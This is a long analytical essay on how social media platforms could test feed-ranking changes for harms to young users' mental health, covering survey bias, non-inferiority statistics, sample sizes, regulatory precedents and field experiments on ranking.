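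*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) followed 373 young adults and found that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 per cent and those of anxiety by 16.1 per cent after a one-week break. This more dramatic result deserves less weight because the cohort study had no randomly chosen comparison group, and people who start a detox when they feel bad may recover anyway.

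Sceptics can point to weaknesses in the randomised trials as well. Participants know whether they have given up social media, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a new trial among groups of young friends, notes that many earlier trials were short and relatively few included anyone under 18. It also calls the results of trials that reduced smartphone use inconclusive. Even a clear improvement in adults over a few weeks would not show that years of use have made teenagers depressed.

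Studies of teenagers mostly compare heavy users with light ones. According to *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, 12- to 15-year-olds in Bradford, England, reported spending almost three and a half hours a day on social media. The study estimates that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of serious anxiety and depression symptoms per school, assuming that social media causes the difference in symptoms between heavy and light users. But unhappiness may instead lead teenagers to spend longer on their phones. The study calls for experiments, as does *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review that describes the harm as real and preventable.

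The trials make it likely that reducing social media use slightly improves the mood of some young adults. It is still uncertain whether the same is true of teenagers, and whether ranking contributes much to the effect.

This uncertainty is a reason to measure mental health first. If the sceptics are right, most feeds will pass the test, and the company will have paid for some surveys and dealt with an occasional false alarm. If they are wrong, the test may catch harm that outside researchers could not have found. Platforms could also run the experiment the literature lacks by randomly assigning very large numbers of teenagers for months.

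The test will be demanding, though. The effect of 0.25 standard deviations came from people giving up much or all of their social media use, whereas a change in ranking alters only part of what people see while they keep using it. If the change had a tenth of the effect, the company would need a very large sample to detect 0.025 standard deviations. Passing the test would not fully rule out harm from the app either. If social media harms teenagers mainly by replacing time with friends, the test could miss this harm, because a girl who gets a better feed still has friends who are on their phones. The new trial assigns whole groups of friends together for this kind of reason.

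### Whether mental health and trust are apolitical

Lubin and Gilbert call mental health and trust apolitical because no political group could credibly deny that protecting them serves the public. Mental health nearly fits that description. American politicians of both parties have pursued the issue for years, and a limit on depression scores does not require anyone to decide which opinions to remove.

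Choosing which populations to study is partly a political decision. Lubin and Gilbert suggest taking extra samples from communities of colour, queer communities and religious minorities. This makes statistical sense if those groups face higher risks, but many Americans would see the list as a political statement. The choice also matters because a feed might help one group on the list and harm another.

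Trust is much more political. The general trust question concerns other people, but Lubin and Gilbert also count reduced belief in institutions as a structural harm, and parties disagree about which institutions deserve belief. Someone who trusts the police less after reading accurate reports of police corruption is better informed, but a limit on institutional distrust would count the change as a harm. Even trust in other people can be misplaced. A teenager who learns to be wary of strangers' messages may give a less trusting answer and be safer for it. Measures of hostility between parties have the same defect, because people sometimes have good reason to turn against a party.

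Pursuing a goal that everyone shares can also burden one party more than the other, which is reportedly why Facebook's policy executives vetoed the "correct the record" notifications. If a limit on distrust reduced the reach of one party's media more than the other's, that party's supporters would probably object even if the questionnaire was neutral. Lubin and Gilbert expect strong disagreement about where to set limits. Whoever chooses which harms to limit would have an easier time starting with depression and anxiety than with trust.

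### Who answers

A very large survey can still be badly wrong. The US Census Bureau's online pandemic survey, which included the PHQ-2 and the GAD-2, had more than 1.6 million respondents in 2020, but only 2 to 10 per cent of the people invited took part. Researchers who compared it with earlier government surveys found that its rates of distress were three to five times as high, and many concluded that the pandemic had caused a huge rise. Kessler and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the kind of people who answer online surveys. In early 2019, another online panel had already produced a rate of serious mental illness nearly three times the official one.

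Unhappy people can also be less likely to answer. In the Finnish study, 13.4 per cent of those who skipped the interview had said they felt fat when others called them too thin, compared with 9.1 per cent of those who attended.

Random assignment removes much of this bias, since both groups in an A/B test contain the same mix of people. It fails to do so if the feed changes who answers the survey. In the invented example below, 10,000 people get each feed. The new feed increases distress but also makes distressed users less willing to fill in a survey.

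| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed users | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Distressed users who answer | 200 (10%) | 150 (6%) |
| Other users who answer | 800 (10%) | 750 (10%) |
| Distress rate in the survey | 20% | 16.7% |
| True distress rate | 20% | 25% |

The company would conclude that the new feed had made people happier.

TikTok corrects for uneven response by training a second model to predict how likely each user is to submit a survey, then weighting each answer by one divided by that probability. For the new feed, this gives 150 ÷ 0.06 = 2,500 distressed users and 750 ÷ 0.10 = 7,500 others, which restores the true rate of 25 per cent. But the weights are correct only if the model can identify which users are unlikely to answer. Yu and colleagues' model relies mainly on demographics, past survey responses and data about the video. If a depressed user ignores the survey and another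 user with identical data answers it, the model gives both the same weight and the bias remains.

When more people respond to a survey, fewer missing answers have to be estimated with a model. A company can pay people to respond. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the team behind a news-recommendation research platform was considering this after very few readers filled in its weekly surveys. The company should also email the questions to everyone assigned to a feed, including people who have since stopped using the app, because a survey of current users would miss them.

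### How and when the question appears

Small differences in how questions are presented can change people's answers. *Comparison of Adolescent Depression Screening Using Orally Administered Versus Written Self-Report Scores* examines screening at a Pennsylvania clinic where nurses read the PHQ-2 aloud to patients aged 12 to 18. The clinic's version asks about "feeling down or depressed" and leaves out "hopeless". A teenager might well answer a nurse differently from a form, particularly with a parent in the room. Question order may matter too, and *A Comparison of Three Measures to Identify Postnatal Anxiety* lists it as a possible influence on its results.

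The PHQ-2 covers the past two weeks, but people's answers may depend partly on their mood at that moment. If a platform places it inside the feed, a user may have just watched something sad or funny, and the new ranking will have influenced which one they saw. The platform could then mistake a passing mood for a lasting change, or miss a lasting change because a cheerful video came first.

The company should keep the questionnaire's wording and layout fixed and ask the questions outside the feed, for example in a message sent on a random day. It can also test whether layout affects the answers by giving two layouts to random halves of a sample. If the average scores differ by 0.1 points, comparisons between apps with different layouts can't reliably show differences smaller than that.

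Lubin and Gilbert suggest alternatives to questionnaires. In the Photographic Affect Meter, a person picks whichever of 25 photographs best matches their mood. This takes seconds and needs little reading, but it measures the mood of the moment, so it is even more easily swayed than a questionnaire by whatever came just before. Sleep and heart-rate data from wearable devices don't depend on how a question is worded, but they are available only from people who own the devices and agree to share the data.

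### Raising the score without helping anyone

Once a launch depends on a score, teams will look for ways to improve it. They could send the survey on Saturdays, or leave the users who seem least happy out of the sample. They could also raise the score unintentionally, by trying many small changes and keeping those that happen to increase it.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) shows how a measure that seems reasonable, such as how often people use a feature, can reward a recommender for serving them badly. In its simulation, people play a game in which they cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and a recommender suggests new neighbours. Since people ask for a replacement only when a neighbour cheats, recommending cheats produces the most requests. A recommender that counted requests as success would keep its users permanently dissatisfied. This is a toy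 model, and some of the recommenders Carvalho trained to maximise engagement did no harm.

Survey results can also become less reliable as a measure when a platform optimises for them. TikTok trains a model on viewers' survey answers, uses its predictions to rank videos, and then runs the same survey to check the result. After launch, the share of answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 2.06 per cent. This alone might only mean that the rankings had come to suit the people who answer surveys. But reports to moderators fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent, and these come from a wider set of users. The improvement was therefore probably real, but all three measures record reactions to single videos and can miss harms from overall use, such as poor sleep.

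The same check would work for a limit on depression. The company could use the average PHQ-2 score for the decision and give a random subsample a longer questionnaire that product teams never see. If the short score improves while the long one doesn't, somebody has probably found a way to improve the PHQ-2 score without reducing depression. The company also shouldn't train the ranking model on the answers that decide whether a feed passes.

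Lubin and Gilbert expect that platforms could eventually use survey answers to find behaviour that predicts poor mental health, then track that behaviour instead, which would be cheaper. But a behavioural measure is easier to game than a survey. If late-night scrolling predicts depression, a company could eliminate it on its own app by logging teenagers out at midnight. Its score would improve even if they all moved to another app, so the company would have to keep surveying some of them about how they felt.

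## Setting the threshold and the size of the test

After a company has chosen a harm, a population and a measure, it must decide how much harm is too much and how many people to survey. Suppose an app asks its teenage users whether they had a certain bad experience in the past week, and 13 per cent say yes. Whether that rate is acceptable depends partly on what the company compares it with.

### What to compare the feed with

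The company could compare the current product with last quarter's version, with a version that lacks a particular feature such as personalised ranking, or with a fixed ceiling. The same product can pass one of these comparisons and fail another, as the invented example below shows. The example allows a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points over either version, sets the ceiling at 12 per cent, and leaves out sampling error.

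| | App A | App B | App C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate last quarter | 13.0% | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Rate this quarter | 13.2% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Rate without personalised ranking | 11.0% | 7.0% | 15.5% |
| No worse than last quarter? | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No worse than without ranking? | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Below the ceiling? | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Comparing with last quarter prevents sudden deterioration but permits any existing harm. App A passes although its ranking adds 2.2 points to the rate, while App B fails with a rate less than half of App A's. Lubin and Gilbert would use this comparison for quarterly changes to a ranking algorithm. It is convenient because the company already has the previous version.

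Comparing with a product that lacks the feature catches old harms as well as new ones. But App B still passes after getting a full point worse in a quarter, because its ranking had been doing some good and now does less. The result also depends on what replaces the ranking. Chronological feeds can expose people to more harmful content, so a company's ranking might easily pass when compared with one.

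A ceiling limits a bad outcome whatever its cause. App C is improving and its ranking helps slightly, but it still exceeds the ceiling, perhaps because most of the bad experiences happen in private messages. A ceiling seems fair for experiences on the app, which the company can do something about, but it would be unfair for depression scores, since an app for depressed teenagers would fail even if it helped them. App B's rate could also almost double without exceeding the ceiling.

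American air-pollution law addresses that last problem with two limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the national air-quality standard as a ceiling on the concentration of a pollutant. A separate "increment" limits how far the concentration in a clean area may rise above a fixed baseline, so that the air there does not deteriorate to the ceiling. A platform could also have both a ceiling and an increment.

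### Finding no harm and ruling harm out

In an ordinary significance test, analysts assume that a new feed is harmless and conclude otherwise only if chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. A small survey can therefore miss a lot of harm. Suppose 1,000 people with the new feed and 1,000 with the old one answer a survey, and 15 per cent of those with the new feed report a bad experience in the past week, compared with 13 per cent of those with the old. The difference is not statistically significant, but if it is real, the new feed would give 200,000 more teenagers a bad experience each week on an app with 10 million teenage users.

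A non-inferiority test reverses the presumption. If δ is the margin, the rise at which the limit is broken, the feed passes only if

observed rise + 1.645 × standard error < δ

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rise and the true rise. With the multiplier 1.645, a feed whose true rise is exactly δ passes 5 per cent of the time, which is what "one-sided at 5 per cent" means. The table shows both tests applied to four invented results, with a margin of 0.5 points.

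| Respondents per arm | Observed rise (points) | Plausible range | Significant harm found? | Harm of 0.5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6 | No | No |
| 56,000 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 56,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

A company could truthfully announce "no significant harm" after the test in the first row, even though its data would be compatible with a rise of more than 4 points. In the last row, the feed is almost certainly harmful but still passes because the harm is smaller than the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the same outcome for medicines. Its *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) illustrates a result in which a drug is measurably worse than its rival but meets the standard.

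The choice of presumption affects how carefully a company will test. Under an ordinary test, a company that wants to launch does better with a small, noisy survey. Under a non-inferiority test, the same survey will probably block the launch. EPA's *Module 6* (2024), a training course on testing wastewater, makes this argument for a method the agency published in 2010. The method presumes that a discharge is toxic, so a discharger with clean water has a reason to produce good data. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity*, a conference paper, objects that the method increases the risk of failing harmless discharges. EPA set that risk at 5 per cent and let the risk of passing a toxic discharge vary with the type of test.

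A large sample does not make up for a badly run test. The FDA warns that careless errors, such as giving people the wrong treatment, can produce a false pass by making the two groups look alike. If a feed raises the rate by 0.6 points but a quarter of the comparison group also sees it on a second device, the expected difference is 0.45 points, which is inside the margin. Surveying more people would reduce the uncertainty around that figure without correcting the error.

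### How many people to survey

Say the company wants to rule out a rise of 0.5 points from a rate of 13 per cent. It tests at 5 per cent, one-sided, and wants 80 per cent power, which here means that a feed with no effect should pass four times out of five. The number of respondents needed in each arm is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ δ²

where p is the rate, 0.13, and δ is the margin, 0.005. The term 2p(1 − p) reflects how much answers vary in the two groups. The margin has to be 1.645 standard errors wide so that a feed at the margin rarely passes, and another 0.842 so that a harmless feed usually does. With these numbers

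n = 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 × 6.185 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 56,000

If 2 per cent of the people invited respond, the company has to send about 2.8 million invitations in each arm. That is a lot, but the largest platforms could do it. Instagram's 2021 survey seems to have collected about 54,000 answers per question. This test would need roughly twice as many across its two arms, all from teenagers.

The sample size depends on the square of the margin, so doubling the margin cuts it to a quarter.

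| Margin | Respondents per arm | Invitations per arm at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.4 million | 70 million |
| 0.5 points | 56,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1 point | 14,000 | 700,000 |
| 2 points | 3,500 | 175,000 |

A limit of "no worsening" therefore needs a margin above zero. With a margin of zero, no sample would be large enough to show that a feed with no effect causes no harm, and the only feeds likely to pass would be those that measurably reduced harm.

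A small rise is harder to rule out in small groups. Suppose an app has 1 million users who are girls aged 13 to 15 in a certain country, and assigns half of them to each arm. At a 2 per cent response rate it gets 10,000 answers per arm, enough to rule out a rise of about 1.2 points but not one of 0.5. To keep the half-point margin, it would need an 11 per cent response rate. More common experiences also require more answers. If the rate of negative comparison were 27.4 per cent, as Instagram found among girls this age, the app would need about 98,000 respondents per arm to keep the half-point margin.

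With 56,000 respondents per arm, a feed passes if the observed rise is below about 0.17 points. Its chance of doing so depends on the true rise:

| True rise (points) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 5% |

### Small harms that add up

A change that adds 0.1 points is more likely to pass than fail. If a company tests 63 such changes one at a time, about 40 will pass. If the company launches those 40 and their effects add up, the rate will rise by 4 points, from 13 to 17 per cent, which is eight times the margin allowed for a single change.

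Adding up the test results would not reveal the problem. A change launches only if its observed rise is no more than 0.17 points, so the changes that pass tend to be ones that looked better in the test than they were. Among changes that truly raise the rate by 0.1 points, those that pass have an average observed effect of about −0.02 points. Forty of them would appear to have lowered the rate by 0.8 points in total.

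The remedy is to test the changes together against a holdout group that receives none of them. If the company launched ten in a quarter, with a combined effect of 1 point, they would almost certainly fail the test. This is one reason to judge a quarter's changes as a whole, as Lubin and Gilbert propose. But they would compare each quarter with the previous version, so small effects can still accumulate over many quarters. A company that made the feed 0.1 points worse every quarter would have a 63 per cent chance of passing each time, and after ten years the rate would have risen by 4 points.

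A fixed baseline would catch this drift much earlier. If the holdout group kept the original feed, the gap would reach 0.5 points after five quarters. The current feed would then have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and almost none after eight quarters. Keeping people on an old feed for two years is awkward, so the company could instead use a new holdout group each year and count the previous year's measured harm against a total allowance.

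Federal air rules apply a similar principle. As quoted in *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*, they require a new source of pollution to show that its emissions, "in conjunction with all other applicable emissions increases or reductions", would not break the standard or exceed the increment.

### Testing many groups

Every vulnerable group that a company tests separately is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a feed harms nobody and the company runs an ordinary test for harm, at 5 per cent, in each of 20 independent groups. The chance of at least one false alarm is

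1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The company should name the groups before the test, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterward will find one that seems to have suffered. In Lubin and Gilbert's scheme, whoever defines the measures also specifies which groups to include and how large an effect should trigger action.

Even with groups named in advance, 20 tests need a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so a group's result counts as harm only if chance would produce it less than 0.25 per cent of the time. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 per cent. Holm's method applies the 0.25 per cent standard to the most extreme result and slightly looser standards to the rest, so it detects more real harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which describes Spotify's rules, favours Bonferroni because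 it makes the plausible range for each result easier to interpret.

Either correction makes the test more likely to miss real harm. With 56,000 respondents per arm in a group, an uncorrected test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of 0.5 points. A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups reduces that chance to 37 per cent. A company that adopted the correction for the sake of rigour would also benefit from being less likely to detect harm.

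Non-inferiority tests avoid this if the feed has to pass in every group. A feed that breaks the limit for one group has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that group's test, however many other tests the company runs, so the significance level needs no correction, as the Spotify paper proves. But harmless feeds will hardly ever pass. If each of 20 independent tests has 80 per cent power, the chance of passing them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

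To restore an 80 per cent chance overall, the company can design each test with 99 per cent power. Each group then needs about 143,000 respondents per arm, or nearly 2.9 million per arm across all 20 groups. At a 2 per cent response rate, the company would have to send about 143 million invitations per arm. Few platforms could do this every quarter, so most would have to test fewer groups, accept wider margins for some of them, or get many more people to respond.

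Repeating a failed test raises the chance of the opposite error, passing a feed that should fail. A feed exactly at the margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A company may reasonably want to collect more data after an inconclusive result, but it should decide beforehand how many attempts it will make and tighten the test to allow for them.

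#### Pooled estimates for small groups

For groups with too few respondents, Lubin and Gilbert suggest multilevel regression with poststratification. The regression estimates the effect in many small cells, such as 14-year-old girls in one region, and uses data from the other cells to inform each estimate. Poststratification then averages these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population, which corrects for cells that are over- or underrepresented among respondents.

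In a simple version, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own result and the average effect across groups:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average of all groups

w = v ÷ (v + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own result, and v is the variance of the true effects between groups. A group with little data has a large s and so a small w. Suppose a group with 2,800 respondents per arm shows a rise of 2 points, with a standard error of 0.9. Suppose also that the average effect across groups is zero and that true effects typically differ from it by 0.5 points, so v is 0.25. Then w is about 0.24, and the estimated rise is about 0.5 points instead of 2.

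If the company has tested 20 groups, the lower figure is usually the better guess, since there is roughly a 23 per cent chance that at least one group would show a rise this large by luck. But if the feed does harm this group by 2 points, pooling leaves three-quarters of that harm out of the estimate. The company should also publish the unpooled result, and survey more members of any group for which the two results differ widely. In this example the feed doesn't pass with pooling either, because the upper end of the plausible range is still about 1.2 points. Lubin and Gilbert expect that many relevant groups will be impossible to measure.

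### How regulators justify a margin

On an app with 10 million teenage users, a half-point margin would allow almost 50,000 more teenagers to have a bad experience every week. Statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable. Drug and environmental regulators have faced similar choices and justified their margins in several ways.

The FDA's guidance describes a trial of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Giving patients a placebo would have been unethical, so researchers compared reteplase with an existing drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase lowered the death rate by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for chance. The FDA required reteplase to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The choice of half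 was a clinical judgement and did not come from the trial data.

The FDA's guidance does not cover tests of safety, and a new feed usually has no established health benefit, so it can't be required to keep half of one. A closer model is the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which also covers safety. For safety comparisons, it bases the margin on an acceptable increase in risk, fixed before the trial. For comparisons of how well two drugs work, it rejects choosing an arbitrary margin because a trial of feasible size could meet it, and says researchers should instead admit that they can't show what they need to. A platform that surveyed 3,500 people and then announced a 2-point margin would be doing what the agency warns against.

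In 2008 the FDA set a numerical limit on harm for new diabetes drugs, after a disputed analysis linked one of them, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry*, explains that companies had to rule out an 80 per cent increase in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths before approval, and a 30 per cent increase eventually. A platform could copy the two stages by ruling out a 1-point rise before a wide release and a half-point rise afterwards. It could also use a much stricter margin than the FDA did, because bad experiences online are far more common than heart attacks, whose rarity forced drug companies to run large trials. A 30 per cent increase on a rate of 13 per cent is 3.9 points, which a platform could rule out with about 920 respondents per arm.

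None of those trials found an increased risk, and some found that the drugs protected the heart. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the rule and proposed minimum numbers of patients instead, including 500 who had taken the drug for at least two years and 600 with cardiovascular disease. The FDA's advisers wanted to require further trials after approval only if the particular drug showed signs of risk. The rule may have been unnecessary, or it may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs, an effect that trials of the remaining drugs could not detect. Lubin and Gilbert's limit would raise the same question if, as they expect, most products passed easily.

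EPA's wastewater test has a much wider margin. In tests of long-term effects, a discharge passes if the data show that organisms living in the diluted discharge do more than 75 per cent as well as those in clean water. If animals in clean water have 20 young on average, the test has to rule out an average of 15 or fewer in the discharge. EPA calls the 25 per cent margin a "regulatory management decision", and chose it to match the level of protection its permits already used. EPA also has a lower warning level of 10 per cent. A larger difference than this in a single valid test is enough to show that a discharge could break the standard.

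The European Union based its limit on pesticide damage to honeybees partly on natural variation in colony size. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) simulated this variation in colonies not exposed to pesticides and put the range at about 23 per cent. Four governments then supported a limit of 23 per cent, eleven supported 10 to 12.8 per cent, four supported 7 per cent and four had no position, according to the Council of the European Union's *Setting a protection goal for honey bees* (2021). An earlier proposal of 7 per cent had failed because most governments thought field studies could not measure a loss that small. The European Commission proposed 10 per cent, which it considered difficult but possible to measure, and ministers adopted it in June 2021, according to EFSA's *Pesticides and bees*.

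The campaign group PAN Europe, which had wanted 3 per cent, called the decision political in *A new guidance document to better protect bees against pesticides* and said that no scientific evidence supported it. The simulations did provide some evidence, but natural variation is a weak reason to accept a permanent loss. If an app's rate of bad experiences moves between 12 and 14 per cent over the year, a feed that adds one percentage point leaves most weeks within that range, but more teenagers have a bad experience every week.

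Ministers also chose 10 per cent because a field study can include only so many hives. A large platform can survey millions of people, so it can usually choose the margin first and then collect enough answers. For small groups, the platform is more limited, as the regulators were, by how many it can include. EFSA (2023) reports that governments could not agree on any limit for bumblebees and solitary bees.

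## Running the tests and what past tests have found

A strict margin and a large sample help little if the company compares the wrong groups. Lubin and Gilbert describe three test designs that differ in how much of the product the comparison group goes without.

### A feature, a team's work or the whole product

| Design | What the comparison group goes without | Where a difference must come from | Response to a bad result |
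|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a large launch | One new product or feature | That feature | General mitigation rules |
| Team-level holdout | One team's recent changes | Those changes as a block | General mitigation rules |
| Whole-product holdout | All recent changes | The product as a whole | Return to the last version that passed |

For a large launch, the company would add questions about harm to the A/B test it already runs. Lubin and Gilbert would require this only for changes that could plausibly affect a whole population, such as a new ranking algorithm, but not a new button colour. If the test before launch is too small to detect harm, the company would test again afterwards, much as drug companies run a sequence of trials.

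Most changes are too small to test individually, and product teams release them in batches. In a team-level test, the team would ask its existing holdout group about harm at least once a quarter. A whole-product holdout works for any company, even one whose teams keep no holdouts, but it reveals little about which change caused any harm.

A company that kept both kinds of holdout could narrow down the cause. In this invented example, recent changes have raised the share of users who report a bad experience by 0.8 percentage points.

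| Group | Bad experience in the past week |
|---|---|
| Current product | 13.8% |
| Without the notification team's changes | 13.7% |
| Without the ranking team's changes | 13.1% |
| Without any recent changes | 13.0% |

Removing the ranking team's changes cuts the 0.8-point rise by 0.7 points, so the company should look at those changes first. If the rate were 13.1 per cent in both team holdouts, each team's changes would seem to account for 0.7 points, and the total of 1.4 would be more than the whole rise. That would mean the changes were harmful mainly in combination, perhaps because notifications bring teenagers back at night and the new ranking keeps them there.

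Finding the cause matters because returning the whole product to an earlier version also discards every useful change made since.

### What a comparison of individuals can miss

A/B tests usually assign individual users at random, so they understate harm that spreads between the groups, such as anxiety among pupils with different feeds. A simple model of this is

outcome = baseline + d × own feed + s × contacts' feeds

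where "own feed" is 1 for someone with the new feed and 0 for someone with the old one, and "contacts' feeds" is the share of that person's contacts who have the new one. If half of everybody's contacts have it, both groups receive half of s, and the difference between them is only d. A full launch adds d + s. With d at 0.2 points and s at 0.4, the test shows a rise of 0.2 points and the launch causes one of 0.6, which breaks a half-point limit.

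The people who post also adapt. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A test on 1 per cent of users can't reproduce this, because 99 per cent of a typical creator's audience still has the old ranking. The Polish party that turned to negative posts after Facebook's 2018 change had no reason to do so while Facebook was only testing the change. A holdout group would not reveal the shift afterwards either, because the party's new posts reach people in the holdout too.

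#### When both groups train the same model

A less obvious problem is that test groups can affect each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large recommender system showed one group more recently published content. The comparison group began to consume more recent content as well, although its algorithm had not changed. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to each group, which limits the influence of friends on one another. They attributed the spillover to training data, because the model serving the comparison group was learning from the other group's behaviour.

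Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win. For example, one video might satisfy 60 per cent of viewers and another 50 per cent. A cautious algorithm shows a random video a tenth of the time to keep learning, so it satisfies 59.5 per cent on average. A greedy algorithm always shows whichever video has done better so far. If it runs alone and the better video fails once or twice at the start, it may never show that video again.

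In an A/B test with shared data, both algorithms learn which video is better from the cautious one's experiments. The greedy algorithm then satisfies 60 per cent of its viewers and wins the test. After a full launch, it no longer has those experiments to learn from. If it gets stuck on the worse video more than one time in 20, the company has made its product worse.

Li and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for a broad class of algorithms when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the test still identifies the better one. As a check, they suggest that the company gradually move more users to the apparent winner. If the average across all users falls during the move, the test probably had the order backwards.

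Their measure is the quality of recommendations, but the same mechanism could hide harm. If a new feed learns that outrage keeps people watching, and the old feed trains on the same data, both groups will see more outrage and the difference between them will shrink.

### Assigning whole groups

A company can reduce the influence of friends by assigning whole schools, towns or regions to a feed. The price is precision. People in the same place resemble one another, so a second respondent from a town adds less information than a respondent from somewhere new. If n is the number of respondents needed when the company assigns individuals, assigning clusters requires

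n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of respondents in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clusters. Ruling out a half-point rise took about 56,000 respondents per arm with individual assignment. With clusters it takes many more, depending on ρ:

| ρ | Respondents per cluster | Respondents per arm | Clusters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
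| 0.001 | 100 | 62,000 | 615 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 112,000 | 112 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 111,000 | 1,114 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 615,000 | 615 |

Surveying more people in the same places soon stops helping. If ρ is 0.01, the company needs at least 560 clusters per arm, no matter how many people answer in each. With 25 American states in each arm, it could not expect to rule out a rise smaller than about 2.4 points. Comparing each state with its own earlier rate would help, because that removes lasting differences between states. There are enough towns to use as clusters, but effects would spread between them because people have friends in other towns and creators have audiences everywhere.

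Assigning clusters of users also leaves the training data mixed, as the experiment with whole countries showed. To separate the data, the company has to train a separate model for each arm, which takes more computing power and leaves each model with less training data.

#### The cost of closed compartments

The most thorough separation divides creators as well as viewers, so that people in one compartment see posts only from creators in the same compartment. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured how this separation affects a feed when no other change is being tested. They kept 10 per cent of viewers in a compartment and cut its share of creators from 70 to 10 per cent. Viewing time for exploration content, meaning new posts from creators the viewer has no connection with, fell by 12.3 per cent. In a compartment with 2 per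 cent of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8 per cent. Losses across the whole feed were roughly a tenth as large.

Fewer creators means fewer posts to choose from, so the best available match for each viewer is worse. One might expect a huge platform to escape this, since even a small fraction of its posts is a lot. Shen and colleagues show that it depends on how exceptional the best matches are. If quality follows a power law, in which a few posts are far better than the rest, the loss for a large platform is approximately

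loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of creators in the compartment and α is larger when outstanding matches are rarer. The size of the platform doesn't appear in the formula. With an α of 15, chosen for illustration, a compartment with a tenth of the creators loses 14 per cent whether the platform has a million posts or a billion.

The feed is equally degraded in both arms of the test, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the company learns how the change works in a worse feed than the one it will launch.

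### What field experiments have found

Most published field experiments on ranking concern politics, and none of those below focused on teenagers or depression. They are still the best evidence on how much changing the ranking can affect people.

#### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This changed the political content these users saw and reduced their use of the apps, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over periods of up to three months. Related experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or demoted like-minded sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that these changes did not measurably affect political attitudes either.

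Because of its timing, the experiment may understate what Facebook's ordinary ranking does. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook took temporary emergency measures after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that these reduced the misinformation in its feed. The ranked feed in the experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the time.

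Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these opinions.

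The ranking had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the ranking's earlier influence remained. This could explain why Meta's experiments, which also switched the ranking off, found no effect. However, only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who choose it may react differently.

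If Gauthier and colleagues are right, Lubin and Gilbert's remedy for a failed test is less effective than it appears, because a company can restore the old feed but not the old list of accounts each user follows. A holdout group of existing users moved back to an earlier version would also understate the effect of the newer one, so the company should include new users in the group.

#### What the ranking puts in front of people

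Effects on feed content are larger and easier to find than effects on attitudes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the first ten from a chronological feed. Over two weeks in February 2023, they asked each person about both sets in random order.

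| | Ranked by engagement | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Political tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 46% | 38% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 16% | 11% |

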